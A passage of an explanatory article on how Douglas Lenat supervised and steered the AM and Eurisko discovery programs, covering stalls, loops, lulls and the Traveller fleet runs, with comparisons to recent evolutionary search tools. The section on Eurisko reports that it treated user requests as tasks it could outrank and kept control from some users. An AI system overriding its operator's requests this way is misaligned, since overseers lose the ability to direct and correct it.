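# How people supervise long-running automated discovery systems: Lenat's AM, Eurisko and Cyc

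## AM and Eurisko, and how they were run

An automated discovery system is a program that generates new ideas in some field, tests them, keeps those that score well and builds further ideas on them, sometimes for weeks. It has no set target, unlike a chess program, which tries to win, or a theorem prover, which tries to prove a given statement. A person, called the operator, usually supervises the search. The operator starts the program, reads its output, and may change its rules, priorities or stored knowledge before letting it continue.

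Douglas Lenat wrote two of the best-known early automated discovery systems, AM and Eurisko, and was their chief operator. He earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1976, later taught computer science there, and died in August 2023 at 72, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). AM, the subject of his doctoral thesis, searched for concepts in elementary mathematics. Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976 and described at length in 1983, applied the same method to other fields and to its own rules. In 1984 Lenat joined MCC, a research centre in Austin, Texas, and started Cyc, a project to give machines common-sense knowledge, according to *Douglas B. Lenat* (2023), a memorial notice from AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence.

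Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM caused surprise and controversy in 1976 because such simple methods seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach. No generation of automated mathematicians followed, and Haase thought it unusual that Lenat went back to the program to explain why.

### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

Lenat (1976) designed AM to model one part of mathematical research, the choice of what to study. AM defined concepts, produced examples of them, looked for regularities among the examples and recorded these as conjectures, but it could not prove anything.

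AM began with 115 concepts from finite set theory, including sets, lists, union and equality. Lenat had first wanted a complete set of starting concepts, enough to derive all of mathematics, and then a minimal one, but he gave up on both. He settled on roughly what a four-year-old might grasp before learning to count, which left out numbers, arithmetic, infinity and proof.

Each concept was a data structure with about two dozen named fields, or slots, most of them blank at the start. Lenat and Harris (1977), in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, print the concept of prime numbers as it stood after AM had explored it. These are its main entries:

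| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Numbers with exactly two divisors |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Boundary cases that fail | 0, 1 |
| Generalisations | Numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
| Specialisations | Odd primes; prime pairs |
| Conjectures | Unique factorisation; Goldbach's conjecture |
| Worth | 800 |

Worth was the program's own score for a concept, from 0 to 1000. The definition slot held working code in Lisp, the programming language of most AI research at the time. AM ran this code to test whether an object fell under the concept, and got back true or false. It made new concepts by altering or combining pieces of such code.

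AM used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which alterations to try. Each had a condition and an action. For example, if very few examples of a concept turned up, one rule proposed the task of generalising it. Other heuristics filled in slots directly or created a new concept, for instance from the overlap of two old ones. Lenat attached each rule to the most general concept it suited, and every more specialised concept inherited it, so a rule for inverting any function would also apply to a permutation. Lenat and Harris report that, for a typical task, AM located about 35 possibly relevant rules and fired about a dozen.

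Choosing the task was the harder problem. With a couple of hundred concepts, and up to twenty blank slots in each, some 4,000 slots might be waiting at any moment, and Lenat judged that in the median case about six of the possible tasks were reasonable ones to do next. AM therefore kept an agenda, a ranked list of tasks that some heuristic had proposed. Every entry carried the reasons for doing it, and every reason had a rating between 0 and 1000. One formula turned these into a priority:

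priority ∝ √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2 × W_act + 0.3 × W_slot + 0.5 × W_concept)

Here the R's are the ratings of the reasons, and the W's are the Worths of the kind of action, the slot and the concept. Squaring the ratings favours one strong reason over several weak ones. For example, reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245 rather than their sum, 400. If a heuristic proposed a listed task again for a new reason, the task's priority rose, but repeating an old reason did not raise it. The priority also set the task's budget, so a task rated 300 might get 20 seconds of processor time and 200 cells of memory before AM dropped it and took the next.

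Lenat found in experiments that the exact form of this formula mattered little. Any good sense in AM's choices came from the reasons that its heuristics attached to each task, and Lenat had written those heuristics.

### From multiplication to the primes

AM had to discover numbers before it could discover primes. It found hardly any equal pairs among randomly chosen sets, so the rule about rare examples put generalising equality on the agenda. Lenat (1983) explains in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the original test for equality picks an element of one set, checks that the other set contains it, removes it from both and repeats. AM dropped the check, leaving a procedure that removes one element at a time from each set and returns true if both run out together, which is a test for equal size. AM then used "same size" to derive a standard object for each size, and the operator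 named these objects numbers.

A task-by-task trace in Lenat's thesis shows the route from there. At task 57, AM found multiplication through an operation that replaces every element of one collection with a copy of another, then pools the contents. It later arrived at multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. Because these routes agreed, multiplication's Worth rose, which led AM to run more tasks on it. AM also found that (x × y) × z and x × (y × z) gave the same results, merged the two, and from then on treated multiplication as an operation on any number of factors.

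AM next applied the heuristic of studying the inverse of any interesting relation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns every collection of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 18, it returns (18), (2 9), (3 6) and (2 3 3). AM combined this inverse with a general form of union, which pools the contents of such collections, to produce the operation "divisors of".

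AM's own methods for computing square roots, factorisations and divisors were slow, and the trace shows that the user supplied better algorithms during this part of the run. Lenat writes a few pages later that AM received no help in this run. That is true of the choice of tasks, since the program always took the top one, but not of the algorithms.

A printed session from another run starts with AM working on divisors. AM first computed 26 examples in 9.2 seconds. It then applied a heuristic for functions whose values can be ordered, which is to look at the inputs that give extreme values. Sets of divisors can be ordered by size, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors.

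- It found no number with 0 divisors and recorded a conjecture that none exists.
- Only the number 1 turned up with a single divisor.
- With 2 divisors it found 24 numbers, saw no pattern among them, and made a new concept.
- It found 11 numbers with 3 divisors, all of them perfect squares.

AM got the last result by taking one example, 49, and looking up the other concepts it belonged to, which were odd numbers and perfect squares. It then checked the other ten examples and found that all were perfect squares but not all were odd. This led AM to add a task to its agenda, to examine the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every one of these roots had exactly two divisors, and in every case AM tried, squaring a number with two divisors gave a number with three.

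The pattern is real. If p is prime, the divisors of p² are 1, p and p², and no other kind of number has exactly three divisors. AM had no proof of this, but it raised the rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600 based on a handful of examples and an estimate that the chance of coincidence was below one in a thousand. The operator typed in the name "primes" for these numbers only after that.

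AM soon used the new concept when it looked again at the inverse of multiplication. It generated 13 conjectures from the single case of 12 and tested them on the 26 examples it had. Two survived, one of which was that every number has a factorisation into primes. AM then restricted the inverse to such factorisations and found exactly one for each number above 1 that it tried. Its resulting conjecture, that every number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

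AM made the discovery in small steps, each from a heuristic general enough to use elsewhere. The heuristic about extremes also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors. In the 1983 paper, Lenat applies the same heuristic to chip design, warships and sets with no members in common.

### What Eurisko changed

AM's results got worse as its concepts moved away from set theory. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which stayed the same while everything else grew. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it seemed straightforward to fix this by adding the study of heuristics as one more field for AM to explore. Lenat acknowledges in *EURISKO*, the main 1983 paper, that this took six years.

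AM repeatedly gathered examples of a new concept, looked for patterns, formed and tested hypotheses, and then defined further concepts that made the best hypotheses shorter to state. Eurisko was designed to also make new heuristics from its own experience occasionally and, more rarely, to change its representation, the vocabulary and format in which it stored concepts and heuristics.

Eurisko represented each heuristic as a concept like any other, with slots, a Worth and a record of its past performance, so that one heuristic could operate on another. Lenat gives the example of H12, a heavily used rule. A general heuristic proposed generalising any operation with a long record of success, which now included H12. Another heuristic did this by replacing an AND with an OR in H12's preliminary test of relevance. The altered copy passed that test far more often but was actually relevant no more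 often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Two of them lasted, one of which forbade changing AND to OR in the condition of a heuristic.

Testing a heuristic takes much more work than testing a mathematical concept, because the program may have to make and examine a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic is any good. So Eurisko's runs were far longer than AM's.

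Eurisko also had a different control structure, with three nested loops and an agenda for each topic where AM had one loop and one agenda. The outermost loop chose a topic, such as games, number theory or the physics of electronic devices, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, for days of processor time. Within a topic the program chose a task from that topic's agenda, and within a task it chose heuristics to apply, at about a minute each. A task could be on more than one agenda. Work on palindromes, for example, belonged to both number theory and aesthetics.

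Before starting a task, Eurisko rechecked the reasons for doing it, since they often became outdated while the task waited. If the task's rating fell below that of the next task in line, Eurisko put it back in the list.

Every loop ended in a review, which Lenat calls a post-mortem. The review of a single heuristic recorded the time and memory it had used and the new concepts it had made. The review of a task counted how many heuristics had succeeded and assessed whether the task should run again. A failed task usually returned to the agenda, along with new tasks whose success might allow it to work next time.

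Lenat made the program stay with one topic because a developing field often seems to stagnate before a burst of discovery, frequently a lucky one, opens up new things to try. A researcher who leaves at the first sign of levelling off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. The same argument applies to a person watching a program, since a period without discoveries is weak evidence that a topic is exhausted.

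Eurisko could also rearrange its topics. In one run it split the agenda for games in two, making a separate list for designing fleets in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the game's 1981 championship. The Traveller list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and days later Eurisko merged it back into the general list. Lenat had hoped that the program would also improve its own control loops, so he stored them as concepts, but every attempt to improve them produced bugs.

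### The machines and the working day

Lenat had the idea for AM in the autumn of 1974 and coded it the following summer. It ran on a PDP-10, a large shared computer, at Stanford's SUMEX facility. The Lisp system took up more than half of the machine's 256k words of core memory. A typical run carried out about 200 tasks before memory ran out, using one hour of processor time over two hours of real time.

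By then the 115 concepts had grown to about 300. In his thesis, Lenat classed 25 of the new concepts as winners, 100 as acceptable and 60 as losers. A year later, Lenat and Harris judged them more harshly, calling half of them losers and half of the rest marginally interesting. The two counts may use different definitions, but in both, Lenat was partly or wholly responsible for deciding what counted as a good concept.

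An operator could sit and watch a run of this length. AM printed each task with its reasons and results, at about one task a minute, and the operator could interrupt to ask a question, rename a concept or redirect the search. Lenat designed AM for this kind of user, and observed in his thesis that a few bizarre choices of task would greatly lower a user's opinion of the program, whatever it eventually found.

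Lenat left Eurisko running all night on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers built for Lisp, and went through the results in the morning. An operator of AM could object to a task within a minute of its appearance, but a bad rule in Eurisko could affect a whole night's run before Lenat saw the results. By the time of the 1983 paper, fleet design alone had taken 1,300 hours of processor time, and the work on three-dimensional chip design took about ten times as long. If Lenat inspected the results about every twelve hours of machine time, he made a little over a hundred inspections of the fleet design work.

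Almost everything known about these sessions comes from Lenat. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) notes that AM had been open to others at Stanford, but that Lenat guarded Eurisko's code and the papers avoided the details of how it worked. White_Flame found the source of both programs in November 2023, in an archive of old Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Eurisko now runs again under a revived version of its original Lisp system, and seveno4 gives instructions for running it in *EURISKO*. Researchers can use the code to settle questions of design, but can learn less from it about what Lenat did with the results each morning.

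### Runs with no finishing line

AM's only aim was to keep working on the tasks with the highest priority. It had no set theorems to find or game to win, so in Lenat's words it could "never succeed or fail in any absolute sense". Spending the whole run on set theory and never reaching numbers would also have been acceptable. AM could not run out of tasks either, because each new concept came with dozens of blank slots to fill. Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM goes on forever, but explained in a footnote that this meant about 100,000 cells of memory and a couple of hours of processor time.

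Letting a program stop itself when its ratings fall risks ending the run too early. In the printed session, AM warned at task 106 that nothing on the agenda rated above 200. It continued, and that task produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians had been studying since the eighteenth century. A cut-off at 200 would have ended the run just before one of AM's best-known results.

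Eurisko's fleets at least had an outside test, which was whether one fleet beat another in a simulated battle. But beating the previous night's design did not show that a fleet was the best available, and there were far too many legal designs to try them all, with some 50 parameters for each ship and up to 100 ships in a fleet. In chip design, Lenat reports, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. If interesting candidates turn up at random, a search that is working well will still go through 500 candidates without finding one more than a third of the time. From the outside, such a stretch looks the same as a search with nothing left to find, so somebody has to judge which it is. AM's memory limit usually ended a run within hours, but Eurisko could always run for another night, and Lenat decided whether it should.

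## What it means for automated search to stall

A stall is a lasting fall in useful results while the program keeps running. It is harder to notice than a crash because the program still chooses tasks, prints its reasons for choosing them and makes new concepts, though hardly any of the concepts are worth having.

An operator who finds few good results in the morning could be looking at any of these:

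- The hit rate has fallen. The program still makes varied concepts, but a smaller share of them are good.
- The program is in a loop, repeating one kind of step with small variations.
- The search is in a lull, and good results will return if it carries on.
- The search has exhausted its memory, or has tried everything that its heuristics can suggest about the topic.

The right response depends on why the program's output has fallen. Waiting helps if the program is in a lull, but not if it is stuck in a loop. Extra memory helps a program that is short of space, but it gives a program with poor heuristics room for more poor concepts. A lull is temporary, so it doesn't count as a stall, but nobody can be sure that a fall in output is temporary until it ends.

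### The falling hit rate

In his thesis, Lenat graded about 200 concepts that AM had defined. He judged some 130 acceptable and about two dozen of those significant, meaning useful, fruitful or well known to mathematicians. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". AM's hit rate was 65% counting all the acceptable concepts, or 12% counting only the significant ones.

Under the looser standard, a concept was acceptable if AM's reasons for exploring it were defensible, whatever the result. AM's poor choices included the set of even primes, which has one member, and an operation that checks whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a third.

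Johnson reports that after its first 200 discoveries, AM began defining concepts with one example or none, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Its hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed heuristics written for sets, and adding new heuristics raised the rate only slightly.

At a hit rate of 10%, AM's next 200 concepts would include at most 20 good ones, compared with 125 in the first 200. To find another 125, AM would have had to make at least 1,250 more concepts, but a typical run ran out of space at about 300 in all. AM also spent an average of 1.5 tasks on each bad concept, or "loser", so 60 losers used about 90 tasks, nearly half of a typical run. The 180 losers among the next 200 concepts would use about 270 tasks.

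An operator who watched only the overall share of good concepts would notice the change late, because up to 36% of AM's concepts would still be good after 400. The operator would see the drop much sooner by looking at only the newest concepts. If each concept is good or bad independently of the others, a batch of ten will contain two or fewer good ones less than 1% of the time at the old rate, and about 93% of the time at a rate of 10%. Ten concepts are therefore usually enough to reveal the drop, if somebody grades them. Such a quick check was not possible for Eurisko's chip designs, because only about one candidate in 500 was interesting.

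The size of AM's decline is uncertain because the two sources count differently. The thesis defines an acceptable concept, while Johnson's article refers to "good concepts" without defining them. The figure of 62.5% is exactly 125 in 200, which is also the result of adding the 25 winners and 100 acceptable concepts from Lenat's other count and dividing by a round 200. If the figure came from that count, "good" meant anything acceptable, and only about one concept in eight was significant even before the decline.

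The figure of less than 10% is harder to trace. Most runs ended at about 200 tasks, before the period the figure describes. Lenat mentions long runs of about a thousand tasks, but in the thesis he says only that performance began to degrade near the end of a typical run. The decline itself is well supported, since Lenat reported it in 1976 and spent the following years trying to fix it. The 10% figure is his own estimate, published eight years after that report.

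### Loops

AM's Compose operation takes two operations and makes a new one that performs them in sequence. When AM rated Compose as interesting, it looked for examples of it and chose Compose as both of the operations to combine. It then composed the result with itself, which produced an almost useless operation that needs five other operations as inputs.

Another loop involved the empty set. AM combined the empty set with another concept, found that the result was equal to the empty set, and gave a high priority to repeating this with a different concept. AM's rules rewarded finding that two concepts were equal, and every repetition met that condition. A mathematician would have stopped after a few cases and recorded the general fact that anything intersected with the empty set is empty.

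Lenat concluded that regular behaviour of any kind probably meant trouble, and added a heuristic to that effect. The heuristic halted most of the loops, but it conflicted with another feature of AM, which Lenat called focus of attention. After AM worked on a concept, a rule slightly raised the priority of every task involving that concept, and this bonus then faded exponentially. AM jumped between unrelated subjects without the bonus, but would never leave a subject if the bonus was too large. Lenat summarised the two rules together by saying that AM should continue with the same kind of thing, but not for too long.

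A third rule lowered the priority of tasks about a concept that had recently given poor results. This helped with ordinary failures, but it would not have ended the empty-set loop, because AM scored each new equality as a success.

It is hard to say how long a search can repeat itself before it counts as stalled, because productive work can also be repetitive. In Lenat's 256-task trace, tasks 156 to 163 restrict squaring and square roots to numbers with two or three divisors, in one combination after another. These tasks led to AM's conjecture about the squares of primes, and a stricter rule against regular behaviour might have cut them off.

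The same trace has a worse episode at tasks 228 to 252. AM used two versions of double composition to build chains of three operations, many of them useless, and the second version recreated many of the products of the first. AM then spent 21 tasks filling in and checking the useless chains. The episode took up a tenth of the run, or about 25 minutes at AM's usual pace. The work was partly useful, because AM eventually conjectured from these examples that the two versions were the same, which means that composition is associative. AM then moved on without help, and within four more tasks it had defined pairs of squares whose sum is a square and pairs of primes that differ by two.

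In the programming sense, an "infinite loop" is code that never finishes. AM had a bug that created a 5% chance of one if the user renamed a concept while AM was working on it. Johnson reports that Eurisko sometimes produced a heuristic that did little except trigger itself again.

Lenat had Eurisko record the average time and memory that each of its functions used, along with the normal variation, so it could detect a function that was running far beyond its usual limits. This check would not have caught AM's composition loop, because every task in the loop finished normally. A program or a person has to compare the results of many tasks to notice that they are all alike.

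### Lulls

AM sometimes developed two theories in parallel, such as those of primes and of numbers with unusually many divisors. The ratings of a theory's tasks go up and down as it develops, and Lenat noticed that they may fall just before the steps that lead to a discovery. When one theory's ratings fell, AM switched to the other, worked on it until its ratings fell too, and then switched back.

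People who watched AM disliked this hopping. Lenat thought it might be an efficient way to manage effort from moment to moment, but probably wrong in the long run, because major advances have lulls. The focus-of-attention bonus sometimes kept AM on one theory through a lull.

One of Lenat's experiments shows that the length of a lull reveals little about whether a search has stalled. Lenat had set the Worths of AM's 115 starting concepts by hand, at values between 100 and 600. He reset them all to 200 and ran AM again. AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. The work just before and after each discovery was much the same as usual. The extra time came between productive periods, when AM had no strong reason to prefer any task and wandered.

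The gaps between discoveries shortened as the run went on, because AM raised the Worths of concepts that proved interesting. When Lenat instead kept every Worth fixed at 200, including those of new concepts, the delay grew with time. An operator who knew AM's normal pace might well have stopped the first of these altered runs during a gap, even though AM would have gone on to make another discovery.

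Eurisko kept a separate agenda for each topic, so tasks in a quiet topic no longer competed with tasks in a busy one. It started with eight topics. When a heuristic proposed a task about a concept, Eurisko followed links from that concept to more general ones until it reached a topic, then added the task to that topic's agenda.

If a list held more than four times the average number of tasks, another rule recommended splitting it into about three. When a list became too short, Eurisko merged it into the list of a more general topic, as it did with Traveller. Lenat wanted the general topic to also take over some of the smaller topic's heuristics, values and open problems, but it inherited only the remaining tasks.

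Eurisko decided whether a topic should keep its own agenda by the number of tasks on its list, not the quality of its recent results. A topic could therefore go days without a discovery and still have its agenda if the heuristics kept proposing things to try.

### Automatic responses to a quiet spell

AM also had an automatic procedure, based on two rating thresholds, for times when nothing looked promising. A proposed task rated below the lower threshold never got onto the agenda. If the best task on the agenda rated below the upper threshold, AM put it back, printed a complaint, and spent a minute or so searching for a better one.

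During this search, AM ran the task-suggesting heuristics stored with its concepts. One looked for any concept without examples and proposed finding some, rating the task at half the concept's Worth. Many of the suggested tasks were already on the agenda, but a new reason raised their priority. AM then lowered both thresholds. If the best task still did not qualify, it lowered them again and repeated the search.

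The thresholds rose slightly after each successful task but dropped suddenly. In one printed session, the upper threshold fell from 500 to 333 before AM had done anything, then rose to 346 and 358 after two successes. Lenat based this pattern on introspection about how a person's expectations rise with progress and fall at an obstacle, and said that someone should test it.

The procedure could resume AM's search, but it could not establish that the search had stalled, because AM kept lowering its standard until some task met it. Lowering the standard was useful at task 106 of another session, when a poorly rated task led to Goldbach's conjecture. In a real stall, however, AM would keep running worse and worse tasks.

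Lenat considered a more selective response, in which each task would have separate ratings for safety, best possible payoff and average payoff, and AM would take more risks when it was stagnating. He left this out because it would have used too much processor time.

Stalls are easier to detect in recent programs that combine evolutionary search with language models. An evaluator scores every candidate against a fixed aim, so a plateau is a period in which the best score does not improve. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, kept its candidate programs in separate populations called islands. Every four hours it emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with a high-scoring program from a surviving island.

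AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, draws on island populations and a method that keeps the best candidate of each of many types. ShinkaEvolve, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released later in 2025, compares each new program with stored ones and rejects near-copies before spending time scoring them.

Islands, like Eurisko's separate agendas, give a weak line of work some time to develop before it has to compete with a strong one. But FunSearch reset its islands at fixed intervals, whether or not the search had stalled. This method doesn't need to distinguish a temporary lull from exhaustion, but it sometimes discards a population that was about to improve. ShinkaEvolve's filter addresses loops more directly and resembles AM's rule against regular behaviour. It can remove near-identical programs, but programs that look different may still repeat the same unproductive idea.

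### Running out of memory or ideas

AM's starting concepts took about 700 words of memory each, or about 80,000 words in total. By the end of a run, its 300 or so concepts took about 1,000 words each, or about 300,000 in total. This was more than the machine's core memory, so AM had moved many concepts to disk. Lenat could produce the trace of 256 tasks only by running AM in two stages.

AM's results could get worse before its memory was full. As space ran short, AM allowed each concept less space and randomly deleted entries from the concept's slots, more often those towards the end. It could also delete whole concepts with a low Worth. Many of its heuristics looked for patterns among examples, so these deletions left them with less data. Lenat writes that AM usually collapsed near the end of a run for several reasons, including lack of space.

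Some of the decline in hit rate that Lenat saw at the end of ordinary runs may have come from a shortage of memory. He thought that the lack of new heuristics had limited AM more than the machine had, which is plausible, since more memory would not have given AM rules suited to number theory.

A topic can also run out. After AM conjectured that the numbers with three divisors are the squares of primes, it spent tasks 168 to 175 confirming and exploring the idea, until every line led to what Lenat calls dead ends "as far as AM is concerned". The pattern continues, though, since the numbers with exactly five divisors are the fourth powers of primes, and a similar rule holds for every prime number of divisors. AM had no concept of these other numbers because its heuristic about extremes had stopped at three divisors.

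The end of the Traveller agenda is limited as evidence in the same way. A better fleet could still have existed, and a new heuristic could have added more tasks to the list. An operator who sees an empty list knows that the current rules are producing no more tasks, but has to judge separately whether there is anything left to discover in the subject.

### Haase's cycle of discovery

Ken Haase rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko at MIT, in a program called Cyrano, and used the experience to explain why such programs get stuck. Haase's 1987 paper describes discovery as a cycle in which a program combines the concepts it has, keeps some of the results as new concepts, and combines those in turn. If the new concepts can't be used as inputs to the process that made them, the program stays at the level it has reached.

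Suppose a program has 115 concepts and one way to define a new concept by combining any two of them in order. It can make 115², or 13,225, combinations, few enough for a computer to list. If it can combine the results as well, the next round has 13,340 concepts to draw on and about 178 million possible combinations. Nearly all of the space a program could explore therefore comes from reusing its results. That space grows too fast for any program to try everything, so heuristics are necessary.

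Haase's example of a good rule applies when some, but not most, of the examples of one class also belong to another. The rule defines a new class for the overlap. Because the overlap is itself a class, the same rule can later apply to it and another class. Another good rule restricts an operation to an interesting part of its domain. AM used it to restrict addition to primes on the way to Goldbach's conjecture, and could then study the restricted operation, combine it with others or restrict it further.

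The rule that failed was called Canonize. It takes two tests that compare a pair of objects, one looser than the other, and looks for a way to convert objects so that passing the looser test before conversion is the same as passing the stricter test afterwards. AM applied it to "same size" and "equal":

same-size(x, y) ⇔ equal(f(x), f(y))

The conversion f that AM found replaces every element of a collection with the symbol T. For example, (a b c) and (d e f) are unequal collections of the same size, and both become (T T T). These rows of T's became AM's numbers at task 44 of the trace.

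In a 1986 memo, Haase identifies two faults in this step. First, AM never recorded the grouping that made the conversion work. It had the object (T T T), but no concept of "all collections with three members" that other rules could examine, and Lenat supplied the connection between the two himself when he named the objects numbers. Second, Canonize was much narrower than its definition suggests. It could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, such as changes to the order, number or identity of their elements. Its first success produced numbers, which it could not handle as input, so it was of no further use and AM never ran it again.

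AM could have used a more general version of the rule in many cases, such as grouping numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, or pairs of numbers that represent the same fraction. By treating each group as a new object, AM could have moved from whole numbers to modular arithmetic or to fractions, much as it had moved from sets to numbers. Cyrano's version of the rule turns the groups into concepts, so that later steps can group them again.

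AM kept making progress after Canonize fell idle. Most of its best-known results came after task 44, from rules whose products it could reuse. But it had lost its only proven way to reach a new kind of object. AM could reach multiplication by several routes but numbers by only one. In another experiment, Lenat deleted the concept of equality before starting AM, and the program never rediscovered equality or found numbers. It spent the run on varieties of lists and sets, producing many compositions but no exciting new operations.

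Haase's account explains well why this one rule stopped contributing, but there is less evidence that his remedy works. The early version of Cyrano reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, and in 1987 Haase was still predicting what the better Canonize would find. Producing reusable results is also not enough to keep a search productive. For example, Compose takes operations and produces an operation, so its output can always be used as input, which is how AM came to compose Compose with itself.

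The account suggests that an operator can check for a stall by seeing whether the program's heuristics still apply to its newest concepts, without judging whether any concept is good. Lenat had wanted to record each use of a heuristic in AM and what came of it, but many heuristics were interwoven in large pieces of code, so he could not easily track them separately. Eurisko's performance records made this easier because an operator could look up which heuristics had stopped producing results.

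## Steering a search while it runs

An operator who decides that a search needs help can change any of these:

| What the operator changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem, including what counts as success | Giving Eurisko the rules of a new game |
| The representation | Breaking up a heuristic written as one block of code into many slots |
| The heuristics | Adding AM's rule against repetitive behaviour |
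| The priorities | Making AM rate sets above numbers |
| The selection of results | Deleting a rule that Eurisko made overnight |

Steering means changing the search's priorities or selecting results. The program keeps its problem, its vocabulary and most of its rules, and the operator only influences what it explores next. Steering can overlap with changing the rules. Eurisko's heuristics could themselves be results, so deleting one also changed how the program searched from then on.

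Recent tools offer much the same choices. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) describe EvoMaestro, a system for steering program-writing searches like ShinkaEvolve's. Most such searches give people no way to intervene while they run. EvoMaestro lets an expert ban a line of programs, merge the ideas of several programs, or use ordinary language to suggest a change. A ban is a way of selecting results, and a suggestion works like a heuristic that the program uses once.

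EvoMaestro also lets the expert set the pace, from leaving the search alone to going through it step by step. The table omits this because it affects only how often the expert can intervene. The table also leaves out work the operator does by hand. For example, Lenat gave AM faster algorithms, and when Eurisko found a valid but slow way to factorise numbers, he replaced it with a fast one.

### Interrupting AM

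The operator of AM could redirect a run from the keyboard, an intervention Lenat calls a kick. To make AM favour sets over numbers, the operator typed control-I, then the letter I to change a concept's interest, then the word "Sets". AM prompted the operator to choose whether to raise or lower the interest, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 10. The operator then repeated the steps for numbers.

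When steered towards sets, AM found elementary facts about finite sets, such as De Morgan's laws, which relate unions to intersections. It never reached infinite sets or diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

AM's priority formula suggests why, if the command changed a concept's Worth, as it probably did. Suppose the concept, the slot and the kind of action each have a Worth of 400, and a kick doubles the concept's Worth to 800. The concept has half the weight in the sum, so the sum rises from 400 to 600 and the task's priority goes up by half. That can move a task up the agenda, but the agenda contains only tasks that heuristics have proposed, and apparently none of AM's heuristics led from finite sets to infinite ones.

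AM did better when Lenat pushed it towards plane geometry. AM defined parallel lines, angles of equal size, and congruent and similar triangles, all as looser versions of equality between figures. It also found operations that preserve such relations, such as rotation and reflection. Lenat counts this as a rise of one level, like AM's move from sets to numbers.

The two kicks can't be compared fairly, because Lenat changed the problem as well as the priorities for the geometry run. He first spent a day entering a couple of dozen new concepts, such as angle and line, whereas the kick towards sets added nothing new. These concepts gave AM's general heuristics new material to work on, and Lenat found them just as useful in geometry as in set theory.

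Little other evidence exists about steering AM. By Lenat's account, every discovery in the thesis came from an unguided run, although he thought a user who already knew which steps led to a discovery could make AM two or three times faster. He planned a much richer interface, with separate languages for comments, questions and pictures, but never built it because AM needed so little guidance.

### Eurisko kept the initiative

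Lenat writes that the user of Eurisko "can request but never demand". When a user typed a message asking to define or change a concept, Eurisko put the request on an agenda as a very high-priority task, but a task rated even higher could still go first. If the user chose a topic, Eurisko gave it far more weight than the others but might still do a highly rated task from another topic. It dealt with interruptions quickly, but only because it had rules of courtesy, which it could weigh against other rules.

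Eurisko also adjusted how it interacted with each user, based on a simple model of that person and the groups they belonged to. Lenat thought AI researchers enjoyed watching a program stay in control, so Eurisko kept control when they used it, while for mathematicians it acted as an obedient tool.

This rule applied to Lenat himself when he started Eurisko on the wargame Traveller. He selected the topic of games by pointing to it with the cursor. That topic's agenda included a task to find examples of Traveller battles, but a few other tasks had higher priority. Eurisko first worked out the difference between games in general and two-person games, and made a note to define some games that were not two-person later. It then started on the battles.

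Making an operator's request compete with the work in progress can keep a whim from interrupting a promising line of search. But the program's own ratings determine which goes first, and if the search has stalled because those ratings are poor, they are a bad guide to whether the operator should wait.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a team of language-model agents for mathematical research, gives the user more authority. The user approves the goals before work starts and can redirect the work at any time through a coordinating agent (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026, *AI co-mathematician*). If the agents stall, the coordinator reports the obstacle and requests help. AM gave a crude version of this signal when it printed that nothing on its agenda looked promising.

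Eurisko's rule applied to requests made while it was running. Between runs, Lenat could judge its results and delete them himself, and he did much of his steering in the Traveller work this way.

### Setting up the Traveller runs

The contest, called Trillion Credit Squadron, gives each player an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to build a fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules set out what each component costs and how it performs. The player first designs individual ships, trading off armour, agility, fuel and weapons, then combines them into a fleet that meets further conditions, such as having enough ships that can refuel. Most battles involve little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

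Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, each about half a page long. They ranged from general ideas, such as weapons and damage, to the working of particular guns and screens. Three were heuristics for managing a simulated battle. They checked whether it had ended, predicted the winner from the trend in the two sides' strength, and called a draw when the fighting was making no progress. Lenat later added noughts and crosses and the board game Go to make sure that his general concepts about games applied to other games too.

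Eurisko recorded when each concept was created. Lenat made the concept of an energy gun at 4.19 pm on 4 June 1981 by editing the concept of a nuclear missile. Less than 14 minutes later, he made a concept for the gun's accuracy by editing the one for missile accuracy. At that pace, all 146 concepts would take about 33 hours, though this is a rough estimate based on a single interval. The tournament was a month away, on the weekend of 4 July.

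Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun. This was a sensible starting point, because the game's designers had modelled the game with linear programming (a mathematical method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints) and concluded that the best possible fleet was about twenty giant ships. Most human entrants built something similar.

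### How the fleet evolved

Eurisko altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated a battle between the new fleet and the old one. It compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, Eurisko designed fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

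Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko kept all the fleets in the cycle but lowered their Worth, then tried a very different design. Lenat compares this situation to a local maximum, a point in a search where every small change makes things worse although something better exists further away.

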